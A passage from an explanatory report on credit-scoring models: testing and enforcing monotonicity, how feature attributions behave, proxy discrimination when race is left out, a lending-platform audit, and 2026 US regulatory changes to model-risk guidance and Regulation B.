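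*Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (Sharma and Wehrheim, 2020) also defines a stronger form of monotonicity, in which the other features may change too. An applicant with at least as many late payments as another must then get at least as high a risk score, however much their incomes differ. Hardly any useful credit score can satisfy this, because two applicants with the same number of late payments would need identical scores, so the model could use nothing except late payments.

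Some expectations concern two features at once. A recent late payment should count at least as much as an old one, for example. Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, write such a rule as

f(recent + c, old, rest) ≥ f(recent, old + c, rest) for every c > 0

In their weak version the rule applies only when the applicant starts with equal numbers of recent and old late payments. They consider this the right version for recent and old, because one more late payment means less for someone who already has many, so a fair comparison starts from equal counts. In their strong version the rule applies from any starting point. They use it for severity: one more payment that is over 60 days late should never count less than one more that is 30 to 59 days late, whatever the rest of the record looks like. (Sharma and Wehrheim also speak of weak and strong monotonicity,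 but they mean whether the other features stay fixed.)

### The feature that went the wrong way

Tan and colleagues trained a neural network on FICO's data, which covered 9,861 applicants and 24 features, then trained an additive model to imitate it. The network's AUC was 0.79. The curves for 15 of the 16 listed features moved in the expected direction.

The exception was "Months Since Most Recent Trade Open", the number of months since the applicant last opened a credit account. The risk should fall as this number grows, but the network's curve rose.

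The curve could have been wrong, since an imitation can differ from the original. But partial dependence, Shapley values and a gradient-based method also gave rising curves, and every method reproduced the network's scores about equally well on these data. Tan and colleagues then tested the network directly by varying this feature alone, across its whole range, for every applicant. The predicted risk rose with the feature for 70% of applicants.

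They do not explain why the network learned this, but overlap with other features is a likely cause. The data also include the number of accounts opened in the last 12 months, which carries much of the same information because anyone who opened none in that time must have opened their latest account at least a year ago. Both that feature and the number of months since the oldest account behaved as expected.

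A small regression shows how overlap can flip a sign. Suppose that default has a correlation of −0.2 with months since the latest account and of +0.3 with the number of recent accounts, and that the two features have a correlation of −0.8 with each other. (The numbers are invented.) Taken alone, each feature points the expected way. In a linear regression on both, with all variables in standard units, the weight for months since the latest account is

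(−0.2 − 0.3 × (−0.8)) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.04 / 0.36 = +0.11

and the weight for recent accounts is 0.14 / 0.36 = +0.39. The months get a positive weight because the recent accounts overshoot. Through the correlation of −0.8, they alone would imply a relationship of −0.24 between months and default, and the data show only −0.2. The positive weight makes up the difference.

In this example, an applicant who waits before opening another account does not usually get a worse score. As the months rise by one standard unit, the number of recent accounts falls by 0.8 units on average, so the score changes by 0.11 − 0.8 × 0.39, or about −0.2. The model still violates monotonicity because the definition holds the other features fixed, even though these two features rarely change separately in practice.

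The same overlap makes the 70% hard to interpret. If an analyst sets the latest account to three months ago for someone with no new accounts in the past year, the network scores an applicant who cannot exist. Some of the 70% may depend on such combinations. The rising curve may also be partly correct, because people who have opened no account for years may include some whom other lenders turned down. An analyst cannot tell from the curve whether it rises for this reason or because of the overlap.

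### When 30% of applicants disappear into an average

The 15 features that passed deserve some suspicion as well, because they passed on a curve that averages over applicants. Suppose that in some model each extra late payment raises the predicted risk by one point for 70% of applicants and lowers it by one point for the other 30%. Partial dependence then changes by

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = +0.4 points per late payment

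The curve rises steadily, as it would for a model that added 0.4 points for everybody. A reviewer who saw only this curve would approve a model that lowers the predicted risk for nearly a third of applicants when they pay late. The average can also hide a large error for a small group. If the risk rose by one point for 99% of applicants and fell by 30 points for the remaining 1%, the average would still rise by 0.69 points.

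Plotting a separate curve for each applicant reveals the hidden group. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues introduced these curves, which they called individual conditional expectation, in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013). They simulated 1,000 cases in which a feature raised or lowered the outcome by five per unit, depending on whether another feature was positive. The partial dependence curve of a boosted-tree model was nearly flat, but its individual curves formed a clear X.

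Curves that start at different heights can be hard to compare, so Goldstein and colleagues also shift them all to a common starting point. They then colour each curve by a second feature. In a model of Boston house prices, the average curve for the age of the homes was almost flat. The coloured curves showed that predicted prices rose with age in districts where homes had many rooms and fell with age elsewhere. A lender could use colours the same way to find out who the 30% are. If most of them have short credit histories, the lender can start looking for the cause there.

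### Searching for a counterexample

With thousands of applicants, the curves overlap too much to read, but a program can compare the predictions directly. It searches for two applicants who differ only in the feature being tested and whom the model ranks in the wrong order. One such pair disproves monotonicity. If the program finds none, there could still be violations among pairs it didn't check.

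Sharma and Wehrheim searched for violations in three ways. Two were forms of random testing, one using a standard tool that generates inputs and the other using a program that spreads its test pairs as widely as possible. In the third, their own method, they first query the model at many points and train a decision tree to imitate it. Because the tree has a limited number of end points, a solver (a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together) can establish whether the tree contains a violation and, if so, produce an example. They then test the example on the original model. If it is a false alarm, they add the model's outputs to the tree's training data and start again.

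In their toy example, a tree assigns a high loan to an applicant with an income of 30 and a contract length of 9, but a medium loan if the contract length is 10. The five training cases contained no such reversal.

They ran all three methods on 90 models, made by applying nine learning algorithms to ten datasets. The solver-based search found violations in 68, spread-out random testing in 58 and the standard tool in 42. The random methods did catch nine models that the solver-based search had missed, apparently because the trees imitated those models badly. (The researchers picked the expected directions partly on their own assumptions, so some of the violations may reflect a wrong expectation.)

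If the solver finds no violations, this proves that the tree is monotonic, but not that the original model is. The original model can be proved monotonic only if it is simple enough to check completely. For a linear model, checking the sign of the weight is enough. For an additive model without pairwise terms, checking the feature's curve is enough, since nothing else in the model changes when the feature does. With pairwise terms, the reviewer has to add the curve and the heat map and check every value of the partner feature. For a neural network, the slope must have the right sign at every possible combination of inputs. Chen and Ye trained networks by penalising wrong slopes at a grid of points until the penalties vanished, and they acknowledge that certification is not yet available for all three of their types of monotonicity.

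| Method | What the analyst needs | What a clean result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | Predictions | The average moves the right way |
| Individual curves | Predictions | No violation for these applicants at these values |
| Counterexample search | Predictions | This search found no violation |
| Formal verification | The model itself, in a form a solver can handle | No violation exists |
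| Monotonic constraint | Control over training | No violation can arise in the constrained features, if the software works |

The last row includes a condition because of the results for LightGBM, a program for boosted trees and one of the nine algorithms. Sharma and Wehrheim ran it with monotonic constraints switched on, but their search still found violations in two of its ten models. Both random methods missed these violations.

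### How boosted trees keep to a direction

If every tree in a boosted model is monotonic in late payments, their sum is too, so the training program only has to control one tree at a time. In XGBoost, another widely used program, the user only has to supply one number per feature: 1 for rising, −1 for falling and 0 for no constraint, according to the documentation page *Monotonic Constraints*.

Suppose the program considers splitting applicants by late payments, giving a value of 0.3 to those with fewer than two and 0.6 to those with two or more. It allows the split because the values are in the right order, and would reject it if they were reversed. Later splits could still break this order by giving some applicants with few late payments a higher value than some with many. *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory,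 2020) describes how LightGBM prevented this at the time. LightGBM took the midpoint of the two values, 0.45, and kept later values at or below it on the low side and at or above it on the high side.

The midpoint rule is safe but stricter than necessary. Suppose the next split divides the applicants with many late payments by income, and gives high earners 0.5 and low earners 0.8. Suppose also that the correct value for low earners with few late payments is 0.7. The tree could use 0.7 without breaking the constraint, because monotonicity only requires their value to be no higher than the 0.8 given to low earners with many late payments. The midpoint rule still caps their value at 0.45.

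Auguste and colleagues propose two alternatives. The quick one caps the whole low side at its lowest neighbour, 0.5. The slower one calculates the limit separately for each part of the tree and reaches 0.7. On census data, their best version reduced the model's error by up to 1% early in training, but by only about 0.1% later. Later trees can correct much of an earlier tree's error.

An additive model can be built so that a feature moves the score only in the expected direction. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), an entry in FICO's contest, uses an additive model partly for this reason. Its successor, *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), explains the technique. The developers replace a feature with a series of one-sided yes-or-no questions and never subtract points for a yes. For months since the latest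 account, the questions might be whether the number is less than 24, less than 12 and less than 6. An applicant at 3 months gets the points for all three questions, one at 18 months gets the points for only the first, and one at 30 months gets none. The points therefore never rise as the number of months increases.

### Three good curves that make a bad rule

Constraining each feature separately does not take care of pairs. On FICO's data, an unconstrained neural additive model (an additive model with a small network for each curve) broke the expected order between features, as *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* (2023) shows. Chen and Ye found a subtler failure in a constrained one. They used Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset that counts late payments in three bands of severity. Their model had to be monotonic in each count and to obey the weak version of the pairwise rule. It learned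 these contributions to the log-odds of default:

| Length of delay | No late payments | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–59 days | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 60–89 days | 0 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 90 days or more | 0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

The values increase along every row, and each row has higher values than the row above it. A reviewer who read the three curves one at a time would find nothing wrong.

For a borrower with one late payment of each kind, the contributions add up to 0.8 + 1.4 + 1.7 = 3.9. If her shortest delay runs on for another month, it moves into the middle band, so she has no late payments of the first kind, two of the second and one of the third. Her contributions then add up to 0 + 1.7 + 1.7 = 3.4, which lowers her predicted odds of default by 39% even though she paid later.

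The problem comes from diminishing effects. A second delay of 60 to 89 days adds only 0.3, because the first has already had most of the effect, while a first delay of 30 to 59 days adds 0.8. In an additive model, these amounts are the same whatever else is in a person's record. Chen and Ye prove that if the curve for the more serious feature levels off completely at any point, an additive model can satisfy the strong rule only by ignoring the less serious feature.

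Their remedy is to put all three counts into one shared term. The borrower then scores 3.1 before the extra month and 3.2 after it. The model is harder to read because displaying the shared term takes a three-way table. Its AUC was 0.802, against 0.800 for the constrained additive model and 0.795 for an ordinary network. Accuracy therefore did not reveal the problem, and it may be unable to. If no borrower in the data has a particular mix of late payments, a model can fit every record perfectly and still rank that mix wrongly.

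### What the constraints cost

Banks have hesitated to use constraints because they might make a model less accurate. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) measured the loss of accuracy on five public datasets with three boosted-tree programs, training each model with and without constraints on the same data. Koklev constrained a feature only where economic reasoning gave a clear direction, and advises leaving features such as age, whose effect is often U-shaped, unconstrained. He also trained models with every direction reversed.

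The table gives his results for XGBoost. The losses are percentages of the unconstrained model's AUC, so a 1% loss from 0.80 would leave 0.792. The reversed figure for the Polish data is based on his statement that the loss was 1.6 times as large.

| Dataset | Training cases | Constrained features | AUC lost, expected directions | AUC lost, reversed directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 9.7% |
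| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 21.2% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.3% | about 3.7% |
| German consumer credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 1.1% | 2.5% |

On the two largest datasets, the constraints barely reduced predictive performance. The Lending Club result is also the closest to real use, because Koklev trained on loans issued up to 2015 and tested on loans from 2017 and 2018. The German test set has only 300 cases, too few to distinguish either of the performance losses on it from zero.

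In the Taiwanese data, individual curves show that the unconstrained model's predicted risk dipped in places as repayment delays got longer, and that the constraints removed these dips.

Credit features overlap, which helps explain why constraints can reduce a model's performance so little. In the invented regression above, forcing the wrong-signed weight to zero lowers the share of variance explained from 9.4% to 9.0%. The weight on the number of recent accounts moves from 0.39 to 0.30 to compensate. A constraint on the FICO feature that went against its expected direction might have had just as small an effect.

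The Polish data are the exception. The AUC loss ranged from 2.0% to 2.9% across the three programs, and the Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes, got about 13% worse. Koklev suspects that 41 constraints are too many for a dataset of this size. But the reversed directions reduced performance only slightly more than the expected ones, so another possible explanation is that many of the expected directions don't fit these companies. A financial ratio can be high because profits are large or because its denominator is close to zero. Koklev says modellers should reconsider the expected directions when imposing them reduces performance nearly as much as imposing the reversed ones.

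Training a model with the directions reversed therefore also tests the experts' expectations. If accuracy falls sharply, as it did on Give Me Some Credit, the data strongly support the expected directions, but if it barely changes, the constraint rests on the experts' judgement alone. Constraining a model, like having doctors redraw the pneumonia curves by hand, builds in an expectation whether or not it is right.

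### Whether attributions follow the model's directions

A lender that has built a monotonic model will still explain single decisions with feature attributions, and these may not respect the same directions. Chen (2023), in *Can I Trust the Explanations?*, worked out when they do for two methods. One is a version of the Shapley value in which features outside the room take the values of one reference applicant, who might have no late payments at all. The other is integrated gradients, a method for models with smooth outputs. It moves in a straight line from the reference applicant r to the real applicant x and averages the model's slope along the way:

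IGⱼ = (xⱼ − rⱼ) × average slope of f in feature j between r and x

Chen's results, for features that should raise the risk, are as follows.

| If the model is monotonic, does the attribution behave? | Shapley value | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| A value above the reference never gets a negative attribution | Yes | Yes |
| Raising a feature never lowers its attribution | Yes | No |
| At equal counts, the more serious feature gets at least as much per unit | Yes | Yes |
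| At any counts, the more serious feature gets at least as much per unit | No | Yes |

The third row also requires the reference applicant to have equal counts. The fourth assumes that the model obeys the strong pairwise rule.

The function x₁x₂ / (x₁ + x₂), which increases in both features, illustrates the second row. With x₂ = 1 and a reference of zero, raising x₁ from 1 to 3 increases the output from 0.5 to 0.75. But the integrated gradients attribution for x₁ falls from 0.25 to 0.19, because the straight line from the reference to the new point runs through a region where x₁ has less effect. The Shapley value for x₁ rises from 0.25 to 0.375.

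Shapley values go wrong in the fourth row when each additional delay has a smaller effect. Let the score be log(1 + 10x₁ + 9x₂), where x₁ counts long delays and x₂ short ones, so that a long delay always matters slightly more. For someone with four long delays and one short one, the Shapley values are about 2.7 and 1.3. That is 0.67 per long delay and 1.3 for the short one, so the short delay looks about twice as serious. This happens because the short delay is added first in half of the orders, when any delay has its largest effect, while the four long delays are always added together and share a single contribution. Integrated gradients gives 0.80 per long delay and 0.72 for the short one, which correctly ranks the long delay as more serious.

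These guarantees start from a monotonic model, so an explanation that behaves as expected doesn't prove that the model is monotonic. Chen trained an unconstrained network on Give Me Some Credit and looked at a borrower with three delays of 90 days or more, one of 60 to 89 days and one of 30 to 59 days. Adding a second delay of 30 to 59 days *lowered* the predicted probability of default by 1.5 percentage points. The Shapley value for that feature still rose, because it also averages over combinations in which the borrower has few other delays. The integrated gradients attribution fell, but as the second row shows, this can happen in a monotonic model too. Comparing the predictions before and after the change was enough to reveal the fault, which did not show up in the Shapley values.

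Integrated gradients did reveal a different fault in the same network. It attributed less per unit to the longest delays than to those of 60 to 89 days, which cannot happen in a model that obeys the strong rule. However, the method needs a differentiable model. The output of boosted trees changes in jumps, so a bank that uses them cannot run this check directly.

### What US bank supervisors expect

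Banks in the United States have no official list of required directions to check against. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly replaced SR 11-7, the model risk guidance they had relied on since 2011. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

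Under the guidance, banks should examine whether a model is conceptually sound, meaning that its design, assumptions and data make sense, and compare its predictions with what later happened. For models that a bank may be unable to judge by their theory, "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical, according to the guidance. The passage does not specify which measures to use or what result would be good enough. A set of partial dependence curves seems to qualify, even though such curves can miss 30% of applicants.

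The guidance also describes "effective challenge", which means criticism of the model by experts who are independent of its developers and have enough standing to force changes. The principles cover models that a bank buys from a vendor, even if the vendor keeps the code secret. The bank can still plot individual curves and search for counterexamples in that case, because both methods need only the model's predictions.

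The agencies expect the text to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and to smaller banks only if they depend heavily on complex models. It covers statistical models and conventional machine learning, including credit scores built from boosted trees or neural networks. It excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. The OCC said in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to ask for comments on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI. In the same bulletin, it withdrew its 1997 guidance for examining credit-scoring models.

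The guidance is not binding and states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that supervisors can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. Fair-lending law, for instance, restricts how a score may use age. For a feature like months since the latest account, the bank has to decide for itself whether to reject a model because its curve slopes against the expected direction.

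## Personal loans: what remains when race is left out

US lenders have to keep race and sex out of their credit models. Even when a model leaves them out and its scores change in the expected direction with each input, it can still score one group lower than another through proxies for race or sex.

An example with invented numbers shows how much of a protected attribute's effect can remain when a model is trained without it. A lender's applicants fall into two groups of equal size, A = 0 and A = 1. In the lender's records, everyone in group 0 has a score of 50 and everyone in group 1 has 40, so past score = 50 − 10A. The lender trains a model to predict these scores without A, but includes a neighbourhood marker N, also 0 or 1, which equals A for 90% of the people in each group.

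Among applicants with N = 0, one in ten belongs to group 1, so their average past score is 50 − 10 × 0.1 = 49. Among those with N = 1, nine in ten do, and the average is 41. The model therefore learns

score = 49 − 8N

Group 0 now averages 49 − 8 × 0.1 = 48.2 and group 1 averages 49 − 8 × 0.9 = 41.8. Leaving A out shrank the gap from 10 points to 6.4. If N equals A for a share m of each group, the remaining gap is 10 × (2m − 1)². A marker that is right 70% of the time leaves a gap of 1.6 points, and one that is right 99% of the time leaves 9.6. A real model has dozens of features, and several weak markers together can predict A as well as a strong one.

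### Two Shapley values for the same person

An applicant with A = 1 and N = 1 gets a score of 41. The average is 45, so her attributions have to add up to −4. An auditor who knows her group can include A in the calculation, even though A is not an input to the model.

The Shapley formula uses an average prediction for each stage at which some features have not yet been added, and analysts fill in the missing features in two ways. Some draw their values from all applicants, regardless of the values of the features already added. This treats the features as independent. Changing A never changes the model's output, so with this method A gets 0 and N gets the whole −4.

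Others draw the missing features only from applicants who share the known values, which preserves the correlation. Once A = 1 is known, N is probably 1 as well, and the expected score falls from 45 to 41.8. A therefore gets −3.2 if it enters first and 0 if it enters after N, because N already determines the score. The average is −1.6. N gets −4 when it enters first and −0.8 when it enters second, for an average of −2.4.

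| Applicant | Score | Independent: A | Independent: N | Correlated: A | Correlated: N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1, N = 1 | 41 | 0 | −4 | −1.6 | −2.4 |
| A = 1, N = 0 | 49 | 0 | +4 | −1.6 | +5.6 |
| A = 0, N = 0 | 49 | 0 | +4 | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| A = 0, N = 1 | 41 | 0 | −4 | +1.6 | −5.6 |

The independent version measures how the program's output would change if someone edited the input. This makes it the right check for direct use of race, and zero is the correct result here. The correlated version measures how far someone's expectation of the score should move when they learn the applicant's group. It therefore picks up the proxy effect, which the independent version attributes entirely to the neighbourhood.

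It also has a drawback, visible in the two middle rows. Both applicants live in the same kind of neighbourhood, so the model, which does not use A, gives them both 49, yet their explanations differ. The reverse happens if the lender puts A into the model. The model then learns 50 − 10A and ignores N, but the correlated version still attributes −2 of the −5 points to N for an applicant with A = 1 and N = 1. An auditor who had only these numbers could not tell whether the model used A directly or depended on it through a proxy.

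Neither version shows whether the lender discriminates, because the model is 49 − 8N whatever produced the past scores. Loan officers may have marked group 1 down by 10 points out of prejudice, even though both groups repay equally well. In that case, most of the prejudice carries over into the model's scores through the neighbourhood marker. Or the past scores may measure how reliably people repaid, in which case the model overrates group 1, at 41.8 on average instead of 40, and underrates group 0, at 48.2 instead of 50. Every number in the table is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires information from outside the model about how the scores were produced or what happened to the loans.

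### Where the weight goes when race is dropped

In *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022) call what happened to N "induced discrimination". It occurs when the influence of permitted features on the result changes because those features are associated with the protected attribute.

In their example, clerks set interest rates by the rule

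rate = β₀ − x₁ − z

where β₀ is a base rate, x₁ is the applicant's relative salary and z stands for race, with positive values for White applicants. The clerks ignore zip code, x₂. It has a correlation of r with race, while salary has none. A developer who trains a model on these rates without z gets

rate = β₀ − x₁ − r × x₂

If all variables are in standard units and salary is unrelated to zip code, leaving out race shifts its effect onto zip code in proportion to the correlation between the two. The result resembles redlining, the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, even though the developer only left out the race column.

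Their remedy is to train the model *with* race first, so that race absorbs its own effect and zip code has nothing to take over. They then remove race by averaging the predictions over the population's racial mix:

score for x = sum, over every group z, of [share of z in the population] × f(x, z)

In the neighbourhood example, the full model is 50 − 10A, and averaging over A gives everyone 45, so the gap disappears. N's weight stays at zero. The lender needs to know applicants' race when training such a model but not when using it.

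Grabowicz and colleagues tested this on simulated data in which the outcome depended equally on two permitted features and the protected attribute. As they raised the correlation between one of those features and the attribute, the feature's average Shapley value grew in a model that simply dropped the attribute. Their method kept it close to its value in the full model. In a second simulation, neither the attribute nor the correlated feature affected the outcome, so there was nothing to correct, but some established fairness methods still gave the feature more influence as the correlation rose.

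They also compared methods on records of reoffending, German credit and census incomes. To make the bias in the reoffending data easier to see, they deleted the records of 500 Black defendants who had not reoffended. Most established methods produced smaller gaps between groups in favourable predictions than their own method did. But those methods lost accuracy, and they either used the protected attribute directly or changed the influence of at least one feature closely correlated with it.

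The remedy fits a lender whose records contain prejudiced decisions, as in the clerks' example. But if the scores in the neighbourhood example measured actual repayment, a score of 45 for everyone would overrate group 1 by 5 points and underrate group 0 by 5. Grabowicz and colleagues advise developers to work with experts to find out how the past decisions were made, and warn that people can misuse any fairness objective to present a system as fair. They also warn that a determined developer can make SHAP show that a protected attribute has no influence when it does.

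### A gap divided by feature

An auditor can also split the 6.4-point gap between the two groups by feature. The independent version attributes all 6.4 points to the neighbourhood marker, while the correlated version attributes 3.2 to the marker and 3.2 to group membership. Two competent auditors could therefore report different causes for the same gap.

The SHAP tutorial with simulated borrowers uses the independent version. In one of its runs, the records understate women's income, so the model predicts more defaults for women, and the split correctly attributes the difference to reported income. The lender should then correct the records, which would make the model more accurate and narrow the gap between women and men. But the tutorial acknowledges that the split would look the same if women in the data really did earn less, in which case there would be no recording error to fix.

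The tutorial's final run adds sex to the model to separate faulty training outcomes from faulty features. The part of the gap that moves to sex counts as bias in the outcomes, and the part that stays with a feature counts as an error in that feature. This works only because the simulated men and women default equally often. In the neighbourhood example, adding A would move the entire gap from N to A whether the past scores were prejudiced or accurate.

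A correct split can also be a poor guide to action. Give the lender a second marker, M, which also equals A for 90% of people and is independent of N within each group. The model now learns approximately

score = 49.9 − 4.9N − 4.9M

with a gap of 7.8 points, 3.9 from each marker. The lender deletes N, hoping to get rid of 3.9 points. After retraining, the model is 49 − 8M and the gap is 6.4. Deleting a feature responsible for half the gap has removed less than a fifth of it, because M took over. Caruana gave the same reason for keeping asthma in the pneumonia data during training.

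### Tools from seven companies

FinRegLab, a nonprofit that studies financial technology, worked with researchers at Stanford to find out whether this happens with realistic lending models. They published their first results in 2022 and updated them in 2023. Seven companies took part (Arthur, H2O.ai, Fiddler, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI). The researchers also tested SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values and measures how much worse the model predicts.

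In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) trained a logistic regression and an XGBoost model to make consumer credit decisions. Some of the companies built their own models, including combinations of several boosted-tree models and an XGBoost model with monotonic constraints. The companies then listed the ten features that contributed most to disparities in these models.

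The study measured disparity in two ways. The adverse impact ratio divides one group's approval rate by another's, so approval rates of 62% and 76% give 0.82. The standardized mean difference is the gap in average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. In the neighbourhood example with one marker, this difference would be 6.4 / 4 = 1.6.

FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* compared the tools with one another and with objective benchmarks, because nobody knows the "true" drivers of a disparity in a complex model. It found that some tools reliably identified features that mattered for fair-lending analysis, even in complex models, but that no tool was best at every task.

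Four of the companies then proposed fairer models, and the Stanford and FinRegLab team added its own method. Two of the proposals were to drop the features most closely related to disparities, though they differed in how many features to drop and which ones. Another was to give some training cases more weight than others.

The remaining methods searched for alternatives automatically. The team's own method changed what the training program tries to minimise, roughly to

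prediction error + λ × standardized mean difference

At λ = 0 this is ordinary training. Raising λ reduces the gap at the expense of some accuracy, and trying many values produces a range of models to choose from. One company combined this approach with a second program that predicts the applicant's group from the model's output, and trained the model to make those predictions fail. Another method tried many combinations of features and training settings without using group membership, then had the lender's compliance staff compare the resulting models.

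The tools flagged relevant features, but dropping those features hardly improved fairness and significantly reduced accuracy. The automated searches improved fairness more and reduced accuracy less, and they also worked on a second set of applicants with a different composition. The best search depended on the model and the measure of disparity. The researchers did not test every possible remedy, and a lender might do better by dropping features less mechanically.

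The more complex models also generally had smaller disparities and better accuracy than the simple ones. This complicates Rudin's case for readable models, at least in lending, because a lender who chose logistic regression for its readable weights might have ended up with a less fair model.

### Following the money on 79,251 loans

All the methods so far examine a model's inputs and outputs. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened after loans were made. It uses data from a large US online lending platform on 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019, including every monthly payment and all the features the platform's model used. Software made all approval and pricing decisions, and the model did not include race or sex.

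Coots and colleagues used a test from the economist Gary Becker. If a lender sets each borrower's price to match the risk, loans to every group should earn about the same, so if one group's loans earn more, the lender has charged that group too much for its risk. They measured earnings by the internal rate of return, the yearly interest rate at which a group's actual payments would exactly pay off what it had borrowed. The platform had estimated borrowers' race from surname and location, and their sex from first names.

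| Borrowers | Average yearly cost of the loan (APR) | Share who defaulted | Lender's yearly return |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 19.4% | 10.7% | between 8.3% and 8.8% |
| Hispanic | 20.3% | 12.4% | between 8.3% and 8.8% |
| Asian | 19.1% | 10.6% | between 8.3% and 8.8% |
| Black | 20.2% | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| Women | 19.6% | 10.5% | 9.1% |
| Men | 19.7% | 11.8% | 8.3% |

Women paid almost the same as men although they defaulted less often, so the lender earned more from them. Black borrowers paid more than White borrowers, but not by enough to cover their higher rate of default. Relative to risk, the pricing favoured men over women and Black borrowers over the other groups.

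Comparing default rates alone would have been less informative. Suppose a lender accepts everyone with a risk below 10%. If most accepted applicants in one group have a risk of 2%, and most in another have a risk of 8%, the second group will default more often even though the lender applied the same rule to both. Statisticians call this the problem of inframarginality. Comparing returns largely avoids it, because a correctly priced loan already accounts for the risk.

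Comparing returns doesn't completely avoid this problem, because a cautious lender may want extra profit from riskier borrowers. This platform did, and it gave Coots and colleagues its target return for each loan. But the targets for Black borrowers and for men were among the highest, so the lender should have earned *more* from them. The researchers also considered whether these borrowers were better at shopping around. Using another 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023, they estimated what the returns would have been if every approved applicant had taken the first loan they asked for, and the gaps remained.

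The most likely cause is that the platform's model misestimates default risk for some groups. The platform withheld its risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained an XGBoost model on the same features. Their model underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated how often women would, but its predictions were accurate for the other racial groups and for men. They also found signs of the same errors in the platform's prices. Among borrowers charged the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men.

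The neighbourhood example produces the same pattern when past scores measure repayment. A model without A pulls its predictions for both groups towards the average, so it overrates the riskier group and underrates the safer one. Real data may not behave this way, and Coots and colleagues could not determine the cause. They mention that borrowers with the same income may differ in whether family or friends can help them in a bad month.

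When the researchers added race and sex to their model, its predictions matched the outcomes for every group. They estimated that using this model would lower approvals by about 3 percentage points for Black applicants and raise them by about 1.5 for women. Average interest rates would rise by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 for men. The law forbids using race and sex directly in this way.

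The audit covers only one lender and only the prices of the loans it made. A lender could turn away minority applicants at random, price the rest accurately and pass the test. The estimates of race and sex are also imperfect, and their errors may make the disparities look smaller than they are.

### What the attributions would have shown

An auditor with only feature attributions would have correctly found that the platform's model made no direct use of race or sex. Similarly, Coots and colleagues point out that if an auditor uses regression to adjust for every feature in a model without race, race will have no remaining effect, whatever mistakes the model makes about each group.

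Splitting the gap in scores by feature would have been more informative, but it could easily have misled readers. Black borrowers paid 0.8 points more than White borrowers on average. Splitting the corresponding gap in predicted risk would show which features made Black borrowers look riskier, and a reader might conclude that the model overestimated their risk, when the repayment data suggest that it underestimated it.

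Women and men paid within 0.1 points of each other on average, so there was almost no gap to split into contributions. An auditor looking for a gap in average prices would have stopped there. The fault was that the prices should have differed, because women and men differed in risk. Splitting the gap might have revealed large contributions that cancelled each other out, as in the SHAP tutorial, but it would not have shown which of them was wrong.

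Overall accuracy would not have helped either. The researchers' model had an AUC of 0.665 without race and sex and 0.667 with them, a difference well within the margin of error. A bank validating the model under the supervisors' guidance could reasonably conclude from these figures that race and sex add nothing.

Finding the errors required repayment records and an estimate of each borrower's group, neither of which an attribution uses. Explanations would still be useful afterwards, for example to find which features raise women's predicted risk.

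Grabowicz and colleagues take group information out of the proxies, while Coots and colleagues show that a model sets fairer prices, relative to risk, when it has *more* group information. These apparently opposite recommendations differ mostly because the models predict different things. A clerk's past decision can contain the clerk's prejudice, which a developer has good reason to remove, whereas a missed payment costs the lender money. People can still disagree about whether a borrower should pay more for a risk that is associated with her group but not explained by her own records.

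### The end of the federal effects test

Coots and colleagues wrote in 2025 that disparities like these could be unlawful under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, even if nobody intended them. For personal loans, that now depends on whether courts accept a new interpretation of the Act. The CFPB's change to Regulation B, which removed the effects test from the federal credit rules, took effect on July 21, 2026.

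Under the old test, a lender could defend a neutral practice with unequal results by pointing to a legitimate business need, unless a less unequal practice could reasonably meet that need equally well. This condition is why lenders looked for less discriminatory models like those FinRegLab studied. The new text covers only neutral criteria that someone intended as proxies.

The CFPB bases the change on the wording of the credit law, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race. The Fair Housing Act forbids lenders and landlords to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that those words cover effects. The credit law has no similar phrase. The CFPB also argues that the effects test pushes lenders to consider race when they design their policies, and that doing so may be unconstitutional.

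About 64,500 people and organisations commented on the proposal, and most of them opposed it. Critics answer that the Supreme Court used the phrase "on the basis of" in *Griggs*, the 1971 employment case that established the effects test. They also cite a Senate report that invited courts to look at the effects of a lender's practices, written in 1976, when Congress extended the Act to race. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), a guide for consumers' lawyers, adds that Congress later amended the Act repeatedly without removing the test. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found that the Act covers effects, and two have assumed that it does without deciding the question.

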